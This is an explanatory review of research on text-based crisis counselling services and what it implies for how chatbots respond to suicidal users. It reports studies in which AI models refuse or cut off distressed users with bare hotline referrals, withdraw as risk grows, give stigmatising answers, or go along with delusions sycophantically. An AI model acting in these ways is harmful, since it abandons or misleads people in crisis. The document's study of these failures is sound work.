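# What research on text-based crisis counselling implies for AI responses to distress

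## How text-based crisis services work

In a crisis text service, trained counsellors, who may be volunteers or paid workers, answer people in distress (texters) by SMS or web chat. The large services are free and open day and night. Suicide is only one of the subjects texters raise. Crisis Text Line's *Text EMPATHY to 741741 to reach a Crisis Counselor*, an introduction for new users of the largest such service in the United States, counts any painful emotion as a crisis.

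People now also describe their distress to chatbots. Text-based crisis services have done similar work for about two decades and have kept records of it, so their experience is an obvious place to look for guidance on how a chatbot should reply.

### From telephone lines to text

Telephone crisis lines have existed for more than sixty years. Written help came much later, and children's helplines were early to offer it. The Dutch children's helpline, the Kindertelefoon, opened a web chat in 2003, and by 2009 the researchers Ruben Fukkink and Jo Hermanns had compared its chats with its phone calls. 113Online, a Dutch suicide-prevention service, also began offering chat in 2009.

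Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit organisation that offers support only by text, started in 2013. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a network of independent local crisis centres, formally established its chat service the same year and added texting in 2021 (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022, *Crisis text-line interventions*). Late in 2021 the federal telecommunications regulator ordered that 988, the country's planned three-digit crisis number, must accept texts, reasoning that people at risk may prefer them. The number opened in July 2022, and people can call it, text it or start a chat on its website. Similar services run elsewhere, including Hong Kong's Open Up, which serves people aged 11 to 35 and has taken messages by SMS, WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and its own web portal since October 2018.

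Text-based crisis services now handle large numbers of conversations. Crisis Text Line (2026) reports over 12 million in the United States since 2013, and more than 17 million including its affiliates in Canada, the UK and Ireland. It handled more than 1.5 million in 2025, which its *Annual Trends* describes as its busiest year. For 988, KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) gives 23.3 million contacts between the launch and March 2026, including 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats, so about a third were in writing. Texting has grown fastest. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that monthly texts rose from 33,279 in July 2022 to 119,747 in September 2025, while monthly chats rose from 75,441 to 92,936. Adding the totals for 988 and Crisis Text Line could count some conversations twice, because Crisis Text Line joined the Lifeline network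 in February 2022.

### Who writes and who answers

Texters are mostly young and female. Gould and her co-authors studied 85,877 people who used Crisis Text Line between October 2017 and October 2018 and answered at least the first question of a survey afterwards. Among those who gave their age, 65.6% were between 14 and 24, 10.3% were 13 or younger, and about 4% were 45 or older. Among those who stated their gender, 77.2% were female, 13.4% were male, and 7.7% described themselves as trans, genderqueer, agender or something else. *Individuals who text crisis text line* (Pisani, Gould and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the same texters, adds that 48% identified as something other than heterosexual and that 28% got help only from the text line. Counsellors recorded suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life with or without a plan, in 23%.

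Crisis Text Line's counsellors are volunteers who work remotely. They take 30 hours of interactive online training in reflective listening, risk assessment, collaborative problem-solving and action planning, including five hours on suicide risk. This is short by clinical standards, and the service compensates by having salaried mental health professionals watch the conversations live. Each supervisor monitors between three and 20 conversations at a time and can step into any of them, Ana Reyes, a manager of clinical supervision at the service, told Counseling Today (2021).

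Other services split the work differently. The 988 network has more than 200 independent centres, which hire their own counsellors under training standards set by a national administrator. In a 2025 survey cited by KFF, about three in four call centres reported staff shortages. At Open Up, paid staff handle roughly 70% of the caseload and volunteers the rest, according to Yip, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Opportunities and Challenges of the First Three Years of Open Up*. Open Up's counsellors also used AI well before the current chatbots existed. The software estimates suicide risk during the conversation, alerts the counsellor when the risk appears high, and suggests replies. Counsellors can overrule the risk estimate and adopt, edit or ignore the suggested replies.

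### A conversation from queue to close

Crisis Text Line's first replies are automatic. They confirm that the message has arrived and invite the texter to say more during the wait, which is usually less than five minutes. Supervisors assign the texters in greatest need at once and leave less urgent ones in the queue. The 988 network sends texts to counsellors in the state that matches the phone's area code. It sends chats to the state that matches the zip code given in a short pre-chat survey, which also asks about thoughts of suicide. If no local counsellor answers within five minutes, the contact moves to a national backup centre. GAO found that backup centres answered about 58% of all 988 texts between July 2022 and September 2025. Counsellors at these centres know less about help near the texter's home. Some people disconnect before anyone answers.

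Once a counsellor joins, conversations follow a fairly regular course. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that Tim Althoff, Kevin Clark and Jure Leskovec found five stages in a large set of text counselling conversations: introduction, problem setting, problem exploration, problem solving and wrap-up. Vera House's *Web Chat Training Tool* sets out much the same sequence for counsellors: build rapport, explore, identify the goal, discover next steps and end the conversation. An invented ten-message exchange between Ines, a nineteen-year-old student, and Mark, a volunteer counsellor, illustrates these stages.

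Ines writes late on a Sunday: "hi its ines. failed two exams and i cant tell my parents. dont know who else to write to." Mark answers: "Hi Ines, I'm Mark, and I'm glad you wrote. It sounds lonely, carrying that without anyone at home knowing. What has tonight been like?" He has given his name, named what she seems to feel, and asked an open-ended question. Reyes says that naming feelings substitutes for a counsellor's face, which would respond to sadness in person. In a text message, she says, "my words have to be that mirror". She says that naming feelings also tends to calm people a little.

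Exploring the problem means letting the texter talk, and Ines soon raises something more serious than exams. "bad," she writes. "i keep thinking everyone would be better off without me." She has not mentioned suicide, but Mark asks about it directly: "That's a painful thought to be alone with. Thank you for trusting me with it. I ask everyone this, because it matters: are you having thoughts of suicide?"

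Crisis Text Line's counsellors ask every texter that question, but only after some trust has formed, and they explain that everyone is asked so that nobody feels singled out. Mark asks Ines earlier because of her hint. She answers: "sometimes. i dont want to die exactly i just want it to stop." Mark follows up: "I'm really glad you told me. Have you made any plan to act on those thoughts?" Ines writes: "no. i couldnt do that to my sister." If she had said yes, he would have asked about means and timing, the further steps of what the services call a risk ladder. If the danger seems immediate, a supervisor, who can see the texter's phone number when the counsellor can't, can send emergency services. That happens in fewer than 1% of Crisis Text Line's conversations.

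Mark turns instead to the support Ines already has. "She clearly means a lot to you," he writes. "What would it be like to tell her about the exams?" Ines replies after a minute, "ok i think. shes still up. and i could email my tutor tomorrow about resits." She has chosen both steps herself. Counsellors try to work this way, looking first at the texter's own habits, friends and family, and adding links to outside organisations when those aren't enough. For someone at higher risk, the steps may become a safety plan, a short agreed list of warning signs, coping steps, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer.

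At the end of the conversation, Mark sums up the plan and checks how the person is: "So your sister tonight and your tutor tomorrow. If the thoughts get stronger, write to us again, at any hour. How are you feeling now, compared with when you first wrote?"

Crisis Text Line and its affiliates count over 530 million messages in 17 million conversations, or about thirty per conversation. The American service says conversations usually last 15 to 45 minutes, while those at Open Up averaged 67 minutes, with wide variation. Some of that time is spent waiting, because Open Up's counsellors often handle several chats at once in busy hours, though they keep to one when the risk is high. Yip and colleagues say they do not yet know how many chats a counsellor can manage before quality drops. Many conversations end without a proper close because the texter stops replying, and the counsellor has to guess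 whether the person has gone to bed, lost patience or got worse.

### What the services record

A conversation like the one between Ines and Mark can produce three kinds of data: the transcript, the counsellor's report, and the texter's answers to an optional survey. Almost everything researchers know about text-based crisis work comes from one of these sources or from linking them.

A transcript records what both sides wrote and when. It shows the order in which things came up, how long each person took to reply, and exactly how a counsellor phrased a question. A phone line can offer this only if it records its calls. Text services also produce a great many transcripts. Pisani and his co-authors had data on 638,265 conversations from a single year, after excluding pranks, tests of the service and messages on behalf of somebody else. Privacy limits what outsiders can do with this material.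 Crisis Text Line removes identifying details before it shares anything, and its *Research & Impact* lists strict conditions for access, including approval by an ethics board and completion of the volunteers' own training. A more fundamental limit is that a transcript contains only what people chose to type. Yip's team point out that anonymity makes it hard to tell whether a user is truthful or safe.

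Counsellors at Crisis Text Line write a report right after each conversation, ticking the topics that came up and marking the texter's place on the risk ladder. Because the service requests a report every time, the reports cover people who would never fill in a survey, including those for whom it called an ambulance. But a report is one person's judgment, and it depends on what that person asked. If Mark had ignored the remark about being better off without her, he might well have recorded Ines as a texter with no suicidal thoughts. The same caution applies when a service measures its success by its own counsellors' ratings. Open Up compares the highest risk level in a session with the level at the end, and both ratings depend partly on a counsellor who hopes to have helped.

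The survey is the only one of these records in which texters assess the help they got. Crisis Text Line asks whether the conversation was helpful, whether the person now feels more or less hopeful, depressed, overwhelmed or suicidal, and whether the counsellor seemed genuinely concerned for their well-being, a rating known as perceived concern. Only 22.5% of texters answered even the first question in the year that Gould and colleagues studied, and Open Up's response rate was 17.4%. Crisis Text Line does not send the survey after an emergency dispatch, so its results exclude the people in the gravest danger.

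The researchers examined how much non-response might have skewed the results. They used 237 variables from the counsellor reports, the message logs and the wording of the texts to give more weight to respondents who resembled non-respondents, and the profile of the texters barely changed. This is more reassuring about age or level of risk than about satisfaction, since a dissatisfied texter may look much like a satisfied one in every variable the team could observe.

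Even complete records have two limitations. They stop when the conversation ends or a few minutes later, so they cannot show whether Ines spoke to her sister or how she was a week later. Also, nobody randomly assigned texters to a counsellor or to an hour of waiting, so someone who felt calmer at midnight than at eleven might have calmed down anyway.

### How many people tell a chatbot

The best public figure comes from OpenAI, whose *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people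 talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) noted.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count and that its estimates may change materially. For example, if the true share is 0.15%, and the detection system catches every one of those users but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else, about two in five flags would be false. The system could just as easily miss people, because a remark like the one Ines made is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes new methods for spotting risk that builds up over one long conversation or across several, but gives no new estimate of how many people are affected.

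Even if the weekly figure of 1.2 million ChatGPT users were several times too high, it would be large compared with the crisis services' numbers. Crisis Text Line had 1.5 million conversations in all of 2025, about every kind of trouble, and 988 received about 213,000 texts and chats in September 2025. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and the same person may be counted in more than one week, so multiplying 1.2 million by 52 would not give the number of people in a year. OpenAI also counted only ChatGPT users, so the number of people who mention suicidal thoughts to any chatbot in a given week must be higher, by an unknown amount.

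## Three views of what the research implies for AI

People disagree about what chatbot makers should learn from crisis text services, which also answer distress in writing. On the bridging view, a chatbot should recognise distress and help the person reach another human. On the counselling view, it should respond much as a trained counsellor does, by staying in the conversation, asking about suicide, calming the person and planning next steps. Sceptics argue that findings about supervised human counsellors, mostly working in single sessions, do not carry over to software, so AI should at most assist counsellors.

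Most people who hold these views argue from clinical guidelines, research on therapy or users' own accounts, and only occasionally from crisis services' records. But each view depends on an assumption that those records can support or weaken.

### A chatbot as a bridge to other people

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for bridging in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, a study of adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Its ten authors include Theresa Nguyen of Mental Health America, a US non-profit, and five employees of Microsoft, which has its own chatbot.

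The researchers recruited people through Mental Health America's website and newsletter in May and June 2025, and 53 gave valid answers. They defined a crisis as an acute emotional state that overwhelms someone's usual ways of coping, whether or not it involves suicidal thoughts. Respondents described the most memorable time they had used a chatbot in a crisis, including what set off the crisis, why they chose a chatbot, what they asked it and what they did next. The researchers did not ask to see the chats. They also interviewed 16 mental health experts, made up of six clinicians and ten advocates for particular communities.

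Trouble with another person had set off 40% of the crises. One respondent was having trouble with a boyfriend who was also their only support. For others, an existing condition had worsened (28%) or life in general had become too much (25%). Four people described active suicidal ideation. About a third said they had no professional or friend to turn to at that moment, a third feared that people would judge them, and a quarter did not want to burden anyone. Many simply wanted to vent. Some wanted advice, including one who used ChatGPT to decide whether to end a friendship and then to word the message.

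Afterwards 60% took an action that the authors count as positive and evidence-based: 22% tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep. One respondent, who got through the night and was able to call a regular therapist in the morning, described the chatbot as "a life-saving bridge when I couldn't access anything else". Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. A respondent who complained that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" gave up and went to bed.

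The paper uses the stages-of-change model from research on behaviour. In the contemplation stage, a person admits to having a problem but is not ready to do anything about it. They become readier during the preparation stage, often slowly and with setbacks, and act in the action stage. Someone who confides in a chatbot has at least reached contemplation, though one clinician told the team that "people are often simultaneously contemplating suicide while contemplating getting help." Using a helpline number requires action, which the person may not be ready to take.

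Ajmani and colleagues therefore want chatbots to use the conversation to prepare people for a next step. A chatbot could help someone name a person who might be supportive, work out what to say to them, practise saying it, or learn what help exists nearby. It could also suggest ways to calm down, which may make the next step possible. They define a responsible response as one that makes the user readier for a positive action and de-escalates any harmful one the user intends. They would like chatbots to work on readiness in a similar way to an online quiz that one of their experts designed for people who were undecided about a sexual health test. Each question taught them something about testing, and the result pointed them to a clinic.

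They insist that chatbots lead people to human support, largely because their experts insisted on it. One expert, who runs a support group for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, said of human connection, "The fact that it's harder than turning to ChatGPT makes it more worthwhile." The authors therefore want chatbots to notice when someone keeps disclosing crises to them while avoiding other people, and then to encourage that person to seek wider support.

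Suicide prevention already has a similar role, the gatekeeper, a member of the public who learns to ask about suicide, persuade someone at risk to seek care and refer them to it. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, an overview for Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and charities, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that someone they consulted asked whether chatbots might be the equivalent of gatekeepers. The comparison is attractive because it sets a lower standard than counselling, since nobody expects a gatekeeper to manage a crisis alone.

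The testimonies are better evidence of why people choose a chatbot than of what the chatbot achieves. The respondents were people a mental health charity could reach, they had all chosen AI, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how many would have called their therapist anyway. The 60% figure is also somewhat generous. The paper classes coping techniques as preparation, so by its own scheme 38%, or about 20 people, went on to seek out another human. Only four respondents were actively suicidal, so the study provides little evidence about the cases in which a mistake would be most serious. The paper acknowledges that a bridging conversation may be the wrong response when someone needs help at once.

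### A chatbot that responds like a counsellor

The counselling view starts with a criticism of refusal. Developers train chatbots to turn down dangerous requests, and a message about suicide can look like one. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) distinguish refusing to help someone come to harm, which is right, from refusing to engage with someone looking for support. Refusing to engage, they write, "can itself constitute a safety failure". They add that a reply that only gives a referral may not address what the person has said.

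In *DistressBench*, a benchmark that scores chatbots against criteria clinicians helped to write, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) state just as flatly that when someone discloses a crisis, "refusal is not the desired behavior". They say a good reply recognises the distress, shows proportionate empathy, de-escalates without endorsing harm, and connects the person to human help and local crisis services. Mark did most of this with Ines.

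Some clinicians agree that a chatbot should keep talking. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), a team of therapists and AI safety researchers, give several reasons in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. Asking about suicide in clinical settings does not put the idea into people's heads and may reduce suicidal thoughts. Interventions that address suicide directly have worked more consistently than those that avoid the subject. Continued conversation may keep someone from acting until an impulse passes, and it rewards them for having reached out, which matters if loneliness is part of the trouble. If a listener pulls back after a disclosure, the person may learn not to tell anyone else.

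To test whether a chatbot does pull back, the researchers asked 43 US therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message and in a different order. The participants put each message into their own words, sent it to OLMo-2-32b, an open-source language model, and marked whether the reply did each of five things: name the risk, show empathy, encourage the person to seek support, give a specific resource and invite further talk. Across 829 replies, the model became less likely to invite further talk as clients revealed more risk factors. The researchers warn that this may make people feel dismissed or abandoned.

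Every new message added a risk factor, so the model may have been reacting to the length of the conversation rather than to the growing risk. Whatever the cause, a person would have found the model less inviting after disclosing seven risk factors than after disclosing one.

McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, discuss what they call hard stops, where a chatbot refers the user to a hotline and says no more. In a passage that Saltz and Leibowicz quote, they accept that the referral may do good but think the abrupt end could be a "missed opportunity". Saltz and Leibowicz go further and suggest that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful. They also point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan.

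Crisis text services make the counselling view somewhat plausible. Crisis Text Line's volunteers work entirely by text, after less than a working week of training. Since people can learn the skill this quickly and the work leaves a complete written record, it seems that a language model could learn it too.

But the studies behind this view measure replies against what clinicians consider good, and do not track what happens to the people who receive them. Judd's team acknowledges that its results concern agreement with clinical guidelines and cannot show the effect on individuals. Goel's finding that a protocol written with clinicians made models less likely to refuse and less likely to give a risky reply has the same limitation. These results are useful if the clinicians' criteria are right, which the crisis services' data might help to establish.

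### The case against carrying the findings over

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) make the sceptics' most detailed argument in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They asked whether a large language model (LLM), the technology behind today's chatbots, should act as a therapist. By this they meant dealing with clients on its own in any setting where a client might be at risk, including a crisis. They identified 17 features of good care from ten guidance documents for therapists in the United States and Britain, and tested LLMs on a few of these features.

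In one experiment, the researchers gave five models short descriptions of fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday worries, and asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models 75% of the time. Neither showed any stigma towards the people with everyday worries.

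In a second experiment, a psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages typical of five serious symptoms, and the researchers judged whether the replies were appropriate. Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, while every model scored below 80% overall. The models scored about 80% on suicidal ideation. On delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model scored about 45%, often because they went along with the delusion. Five therapy chatbots publicly available at the time replied appropriately to about half of the messages, but this figure is rough because each chatbot was tested on only ten messages.

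Moore and colleagues call these practical barriers. Another is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily, whereas therapists must sometimes challenge their clients. Moore and colleagues accept that a future model might overcome such problems. They limit their findings to systems like those of April 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then.

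They regard other barriers as foundational. Therapy works largely through the therapeutic alliance, the relationship between therapist and client, and they argue that this takes two people, each with an identity and something at stake. People find it easier to confide in a chatbot because no one is there. For the same reason, they say, a chatbot cannot give someone full practice at being in a human relationship, including its discomfort. A therapist can also visit a client's home, work with other carers or arrange a hospital stay.

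Moore's team knew of only one randomised trial of an LLM therapist, and it fits this argument. The chatbot, Therabot, reduced some common symptoms more than a waiting list did, but the researchers excluded people with active suicidal ideation, and clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent. Moore's team would rather see language models play patients for trainee therapists, take medical histories, label parts of a session for a human to check, or help people find a therapist and claim on their insurance.

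This may not all apply to crisis text work. A texter and a counsellor are strangers who usually spend less than an hour together, so they form no long alliance, and the counsellor, like a language model, cannot visit anyone. Moore and colleagues also set aside the social support that language models might give outside clinical settings. Their point about what a therapist can do beyond the conversation is harder to dismiss, because a crisis counsellor is watched by a supervisor who can step in or send an ambulance.

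Professional bodies take a similar view. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) accepts chatbots as a "supportive adjunct, not substitute" within ongoing therapy. It says there is no scientific consensus that they have the necessary abilities, which include knowing the limits of their own knowledge, understanding a user's history, reading non-verbal cues and assessing risk. It calls their handling of a crisis "limited and unpredictable" and warns against relying on an app alone in an emergency. It says developers should keep reminding users that they are talking to AI, limit the chatbot's memory so that it does not create the illusion of a continuing relationship, and detect and interrupt harmful conversations, such as those involving self-harm. Roman Raczka, president of the British Psychological Society, likewise says in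 *AI driven psychosis* (2025) that AI "should not replace the human support essential to mental healthcare".

The American advice to interrupt is hard to reconcile with the views of the therapists in Judd's study, who considered it good practice to invite the person to keep talking. Interrupting could mean pausing to bring in a human, or it could mean ending the exchange and leaving the person alone.

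Crisis services mostly side with the sceptics. Samaritans, the British helpline charity, writes in *Using AI for emotional support* (2026) that AI "can never replace a real conversation" because it cannot "hear the crack in your voice". Its policy briefing, *AI Chatbots* (2026), raises worries that safeguards weaken in long conversations and that chatbots create an illusion of empathy without understanding or accountability. The charity would let chatbots simulate relationships only to help people practise particular skills, such as communication, and would rule out simulated friendship, romance and therapy. A crisis volunteer argues from experience in *AI is Fundamentally Unable to Replace Human Mental Health Workers* (2026), an op-ed published by EFPSA, a European federation of psychology students. The volunteer describes an hour's conversation that takes someone from extreme distress to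 calm, with a safety plan in place.

Some of these arguments would also rule out human counselling by text. A counsellor working by text cannot hear a person's voice or see their face, so if those cues were essential, crisis text services could not work. The more serious objections remain, about whether anyone really cares, who is accountable and who can act.

Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, criticises even AI that only assists counsellors, on the grounds that people in crisis have often not meaningfully consented to it. Trans Lifeline, a US peer-support line, keeps machine learning out of its support. Crisis Text Line uses AI for training and for deciding who needs help first, but leaves every conversation to humans. Open Up's software, described earlier, goes further by suggesting replies. Neville also interviewed Crisis Text Line volunteers who used AI more loosely than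 policy allows, looking up advice in ChatGPT and, in one case, pasting parts of real conversations into it.

Neville also cites an Australian survey in which both the general public and users of Lifeline, a large crisis service, overwhelmingly preferred a real person to an automated system. About half said they would be less likely to use a service that relied on automation. The survey came out in 2022, before ChatGPT, and was about crisis services, where people expect a human. Ajmani's respondents had already decided to confide in a machine, so both findings may be accurate for the groups they describe.

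### Where the views overlap

If Ines had typed her messages to a chatbot, Ajmani's team would want it to take her remark about being better off gone seriously, ask who might support her, and help her decide what to tell her sister. The therapists in Judd's study would look for a reply that names the risk, shows concern, points her to other people and to a specific service, and invites her to keep talking. A single reply could satisfy both groups. Goel and colleagues want a sensitive response to come with access to human support, and Rein and colleagues mark a chatbot down if it leaves out the crisis service or safety step that clinicians specified.

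Sceptics agree with some of this. Samaritans says a chatbot can help people explore sources of support or prepare what to say to someone they trust, which is close to what Ajmani's team recommends. Crisis Text Line favours technology that "supports, rather than replaces, human connection", yet in August 2026 it agreed to help write safety standards for AI products that young people use. In Crisis Text Line's announcement, the institute behind the standards says that millions of crisis conversations have taught the service how young people signal distress. The service evidently believes that at least this part of its experience applies to AI.

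The three views lead to different responses when the conversation goes badly. If Ines refuses to tell anyone, a bridging chatbot keeps working on her readiness to do so. A counselling chatbot might aim only to help her get through the night calmly, with a plan for the morning. A sceptic would say that each further hour makes the chatbot more of a substitute for help it cannot give. If Ines instead says that she has a suicide plan and the means to carry it out, Mark could turn to his supervisor. But as of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected users at risk of suicide directly to a human, rather than only naming a service.

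The companies had not settled on one approach either. According to the same overview, Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect users who seemed at high risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT was meant to offer empathy and grounding exercises, which direct attention to one's surroundings, while steering people towards professional care. In March 2026 more than 50 people from AI companies, crisis services, professional bodies and research, along with people who had been suicidal, met at OpenAI's offices in New York to discuss such differences. They broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to grade their own systems by their own standards. They also regarded the handover from chatbot to human as a central and largely unsolved problem.

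### The questions on which they part

Seven questions lie beneath these disagreements, and evidence can at least narrow most of them.

1. Is disclosure in writing different? If writing itself makes people franker, what texters tell counsellors is a good guide to what users will tell a chatbot. If people open up to chatbots because no human is there to judge them, as many of Ajmani's respondents suggested, transcripts of conversations with humans may be a poorer guide.

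2. Can anyone judge suicide risk from text? A chatbot cannot build a bridge for someone whose distress it has missed, and a counselling chatbot would also have to decide when talking is no longer enough. If trained counsellors often misjudge risk in writing, any design that sorts users by risk level will inherit the problem.

3. Do text conversations help at all? The counselling view depends on this most heavily, since there is little point in imitating a service that does no good. The bridging view could survive a disappointing answer, provided that the help on the far side works.

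4. Which of a counsellor's behaviours cause the benefit? Mark named feelings, asked about suicide and drew out a plan. A chatbot can copy all three. But if Ines felt better mainly because an hour had passed, or because she had finally told somebody, copying his technique would achieve less than the transcript suggests.

5. Does the benefit require a human? A chatbot can write the same caring sentences as a counsellor, and the dispute is over whether they still help a reader who knows that nobody wrote them. Much of the sceptics' case rests on the answer.

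6. Does referral lead to help? The bridging view is most exposed here, because a bridge that nobody crosses is of little use. None of Ajmani's 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, but only three had described themselves as likely to use one in the first place. Whether people take up a referral may depend on how the chatbot makes it and to whom it refers them.

7. Do findings from single sessions hold for open-ended use? Crisis conversations end, and a texter who returns will often get a different counsellor. A chatbot is there every night and may remember the last one. A reply that would help Ines on the first Sunday might do harm on the fortieth, if by then she has stopped talking to her sister.

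## What people disclose in writing

Mark learned about Ines's suicidal thoughts from a hint and a direct question. On the phone, she might have told him the same thing, mentioned only her exams, or never rung. Writing may make people more candid, or people with suicidal thoughts may prefer to write. In the second case, the services' figures show who contacts them but little about how writing affects what people disclose.

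### The gap between chat and phone

The best-known gap between chat users and callers is in the US Lifeline, the network that became 988. Lake and colleagues (2022), in *Lifeline Crisis Chat*, studied 1,034 chats from 2015. In 869 of them (84%), the user had ticked current or recent suicidal thoughts on the pre-chat survey. The estimate for people who phone the Lifeline is 23%.

These two numbers measure different things. Every chat user gets the question on the form, which covers recent as well as current suicidal thoughts. The phone figure comes from observers listening to calls, who can count suicidal thoughts only if somebody mentions them, and often nobody does. Medical Xpress reported in 2016 that counsellors at ten crisis lines visited by RAND researchers asked 62% of callers about current suicidal thoughts.

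As a rough calculation, suppose the 23% and the 62% describe similar calls. If the callers who weren't asked were like the rest, the true share with suicidal thoughts would be about 37%. If all of them were suicidal, it would be 61%, still well below 84%. So either many callers who had suicidal thoughts said they didn't, or the people who chat differ from the people who call.

Lake's team also developed a coding scheme for the chat transcripts and compared the results with the answers users had given on the form before the chat. Of the 869 chats with people who had ticked suicidal thoughts, counsellors built rapport in 93.3%, worked on solving problems in 70.1% and assessed suicide risk in 67.7%. In roughly 280 chats, the user had just reported suicidal thoughts and the counsellor did not assess the risk. How often counsellors assessed risk, and how much the transcript revealed about it,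 both varied with what the user had ticked.

Some people raise suicide themselves, so a chat without a risk assessment may still contain a disclosure. But the counsellor then learns only what the person volunteers, which can leave out the most urgent information. MacDonald, a practitioner who blogs about crisis work, writes that people sometimes make contact when they are already in immediate danger and will readily say so, but only if asked.

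Forms also miss some people who have had suicidal thoughts. According to Crisis Now, a publication on crisis care, about two-thirds of Lifeline chat users tick a box for current suicidal thoughts, but the workers who answer them find that most have had such thoughts, whatever they ticked.

### Easier to write, or different people?

Writing does not seem to draw out suicidal thoughts by itself, since not every written service reports a high share of them. Crisis Text Line's counsellors recorded suicidal ideation in 23% of texters, the same as the estimate for people who phone the Lifeline. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* reports a share of 20.7% among 6,962 users of krisenchat, a German service that answers young people by WhatsApp and SMS. *Texting for help*, by Sindahl, Cote and colleagues, counted 444 sessions about suicidality among 6,060 at the Danish children's helpline,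 or about 7%. *Users’ Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services* reports that volunteers on a Swedish chat line specifically for suicide put the figure at 49% of contacts.

All of these people were writing, but the services differ in whom they invite and who counts the disclosures. Children contact a helpline about problems such as bullying and divorce, while someone who opens a chat with a suicide prevention line has already suggested that they may be suicidal. The 84% is therefore weak evidence that people disclose more in writing.

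Comparisons within a single service are fairer, because callers and chatters have at least chosen the same organisation. Haner and Pepler's *"Live Chat" Clients at Kids Help Phone* compares questionnaire answers from 232 phone clients and 230 chat clients of a Canadian helpline for young people. Chat clients were more likely to have come about mental health or suicide, to be non-heterosexual, and to identify as Asian or as Black African or Caribbean. A young person might find it easier to reveal their sexual orientation in writing, but writing can hardly explain a difference in ethnic background, so chat and phone must have drawn different groups of young people.

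Some of the chat clients' distress clearly predated the conversation. In the dissertation *Adolescent and Emerging Adult Help Seeking Using Anonymous Telephone and Live Chat*, Haner (2016) gave a standard symptom questionnaire to 465 adolescents waiting in the same service's chat queue, and 64% scored in the clinical range for affective problems such as depression. Without matching scores from people waiting on the phone, this doesn't prove that chatters were worse off than callers.

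The early Dutch research is often cited here too, but it bears on the question only indirectly. In *Children's experiences with chat support and telephone support*, Fukkink and Hermanns (2009) surveyed 902 children before and after they contacted the Kindertelefoon, and followed up 213 of them, many of whom had relatively severe emotional problems. In a second paper, *Counseling children at a helpline*, the same researchers found that both adult judges and the children rated chat conversations as better than phone conversations. Children may well disclose more in a better conversation, but these ratings did not measure how much they disclosed.

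The largest comparison found no notable differences between the concerns young people raised by phone, web chat and email. *Help-Seeking from a National Youth Helpline in Australia* (Watling, Batchelor and colleagues, 2021) covers 449,814 counselling contacts with Kids Helpline between 2012 and 2018. After each contact, the counsellor chose from a list of 49 concerns, recording up to four that the young person had wanted to talk about, and the researchers sorted these into broad groups. Emotional wellbeing and mental health came up in 53.2% of phone contacts, 57.3% of web chats and 58.2% of emails. Suicide-related concerns came up in 12% of contacts overall. Such broad groups could hide a difference in suicidal thoughts, and the ages also differed, with teenagers making about two-thirds of the web chats but only 41% of the calls. Still, a gap anything like the Lifeline's would be hard to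 miss in data of this size.

Watling's team did find one subject, identity and self-concept, that came up much more in writing. Among trans and gender-diverse young people, it arose in 23.9% of phone contacts, 30.5% of web chats and 41.1% of emails. This could be because certain subjects are hard to say aloud and easier to write down slowly, or because people with questions about identity prefer email.

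The figures suggest that most of the Lifeline gap comes from who uses chat and how the services count, with a smaller contribution from writing itself. But self-selection and the effect of writing partly overlap. Someone who can't bear to say the word suicide aloud may choose chat for that reason. This person looks like self-selection in the statistics, but might have told nobody without a written service.

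### Why people choose to write

Interviews can reveal such cases. For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026), LaForge, Teo and colleagues interviewed 39 people aged 18 to 25 in Oregon who had all had suicidal thoughts at some point. Two-thirds had used a crisis text service. Kate LaForge, who did the interviews, was a volunteer crisis text counsellor and told the participants so.

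Many of the texters most valued not having to speak aloud. One had texted a crisis service from a bus and another during a lecture. Paul (the names are pseudonyms) knew that his parents would hear him if he phoned. Alex had lived in abusive homes where speaking to a counsellor aloud could have been dangerous. People in these situations would often have had no contact with a counsellor if they couldn't write.

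Others liked having time to think. Jazz found phone calls stressful because he had to answer on the spot, whereas in a text he could write what he wanted and then adjust it. Alex said a pause on the phone can make it seem that something is wrong, while a pause between texts goes unnoticed. Oliver had never contacted a crisis line but said he would text one, because suicidal thoughts are hard to say out loud and "it's a lot easier just to type it."

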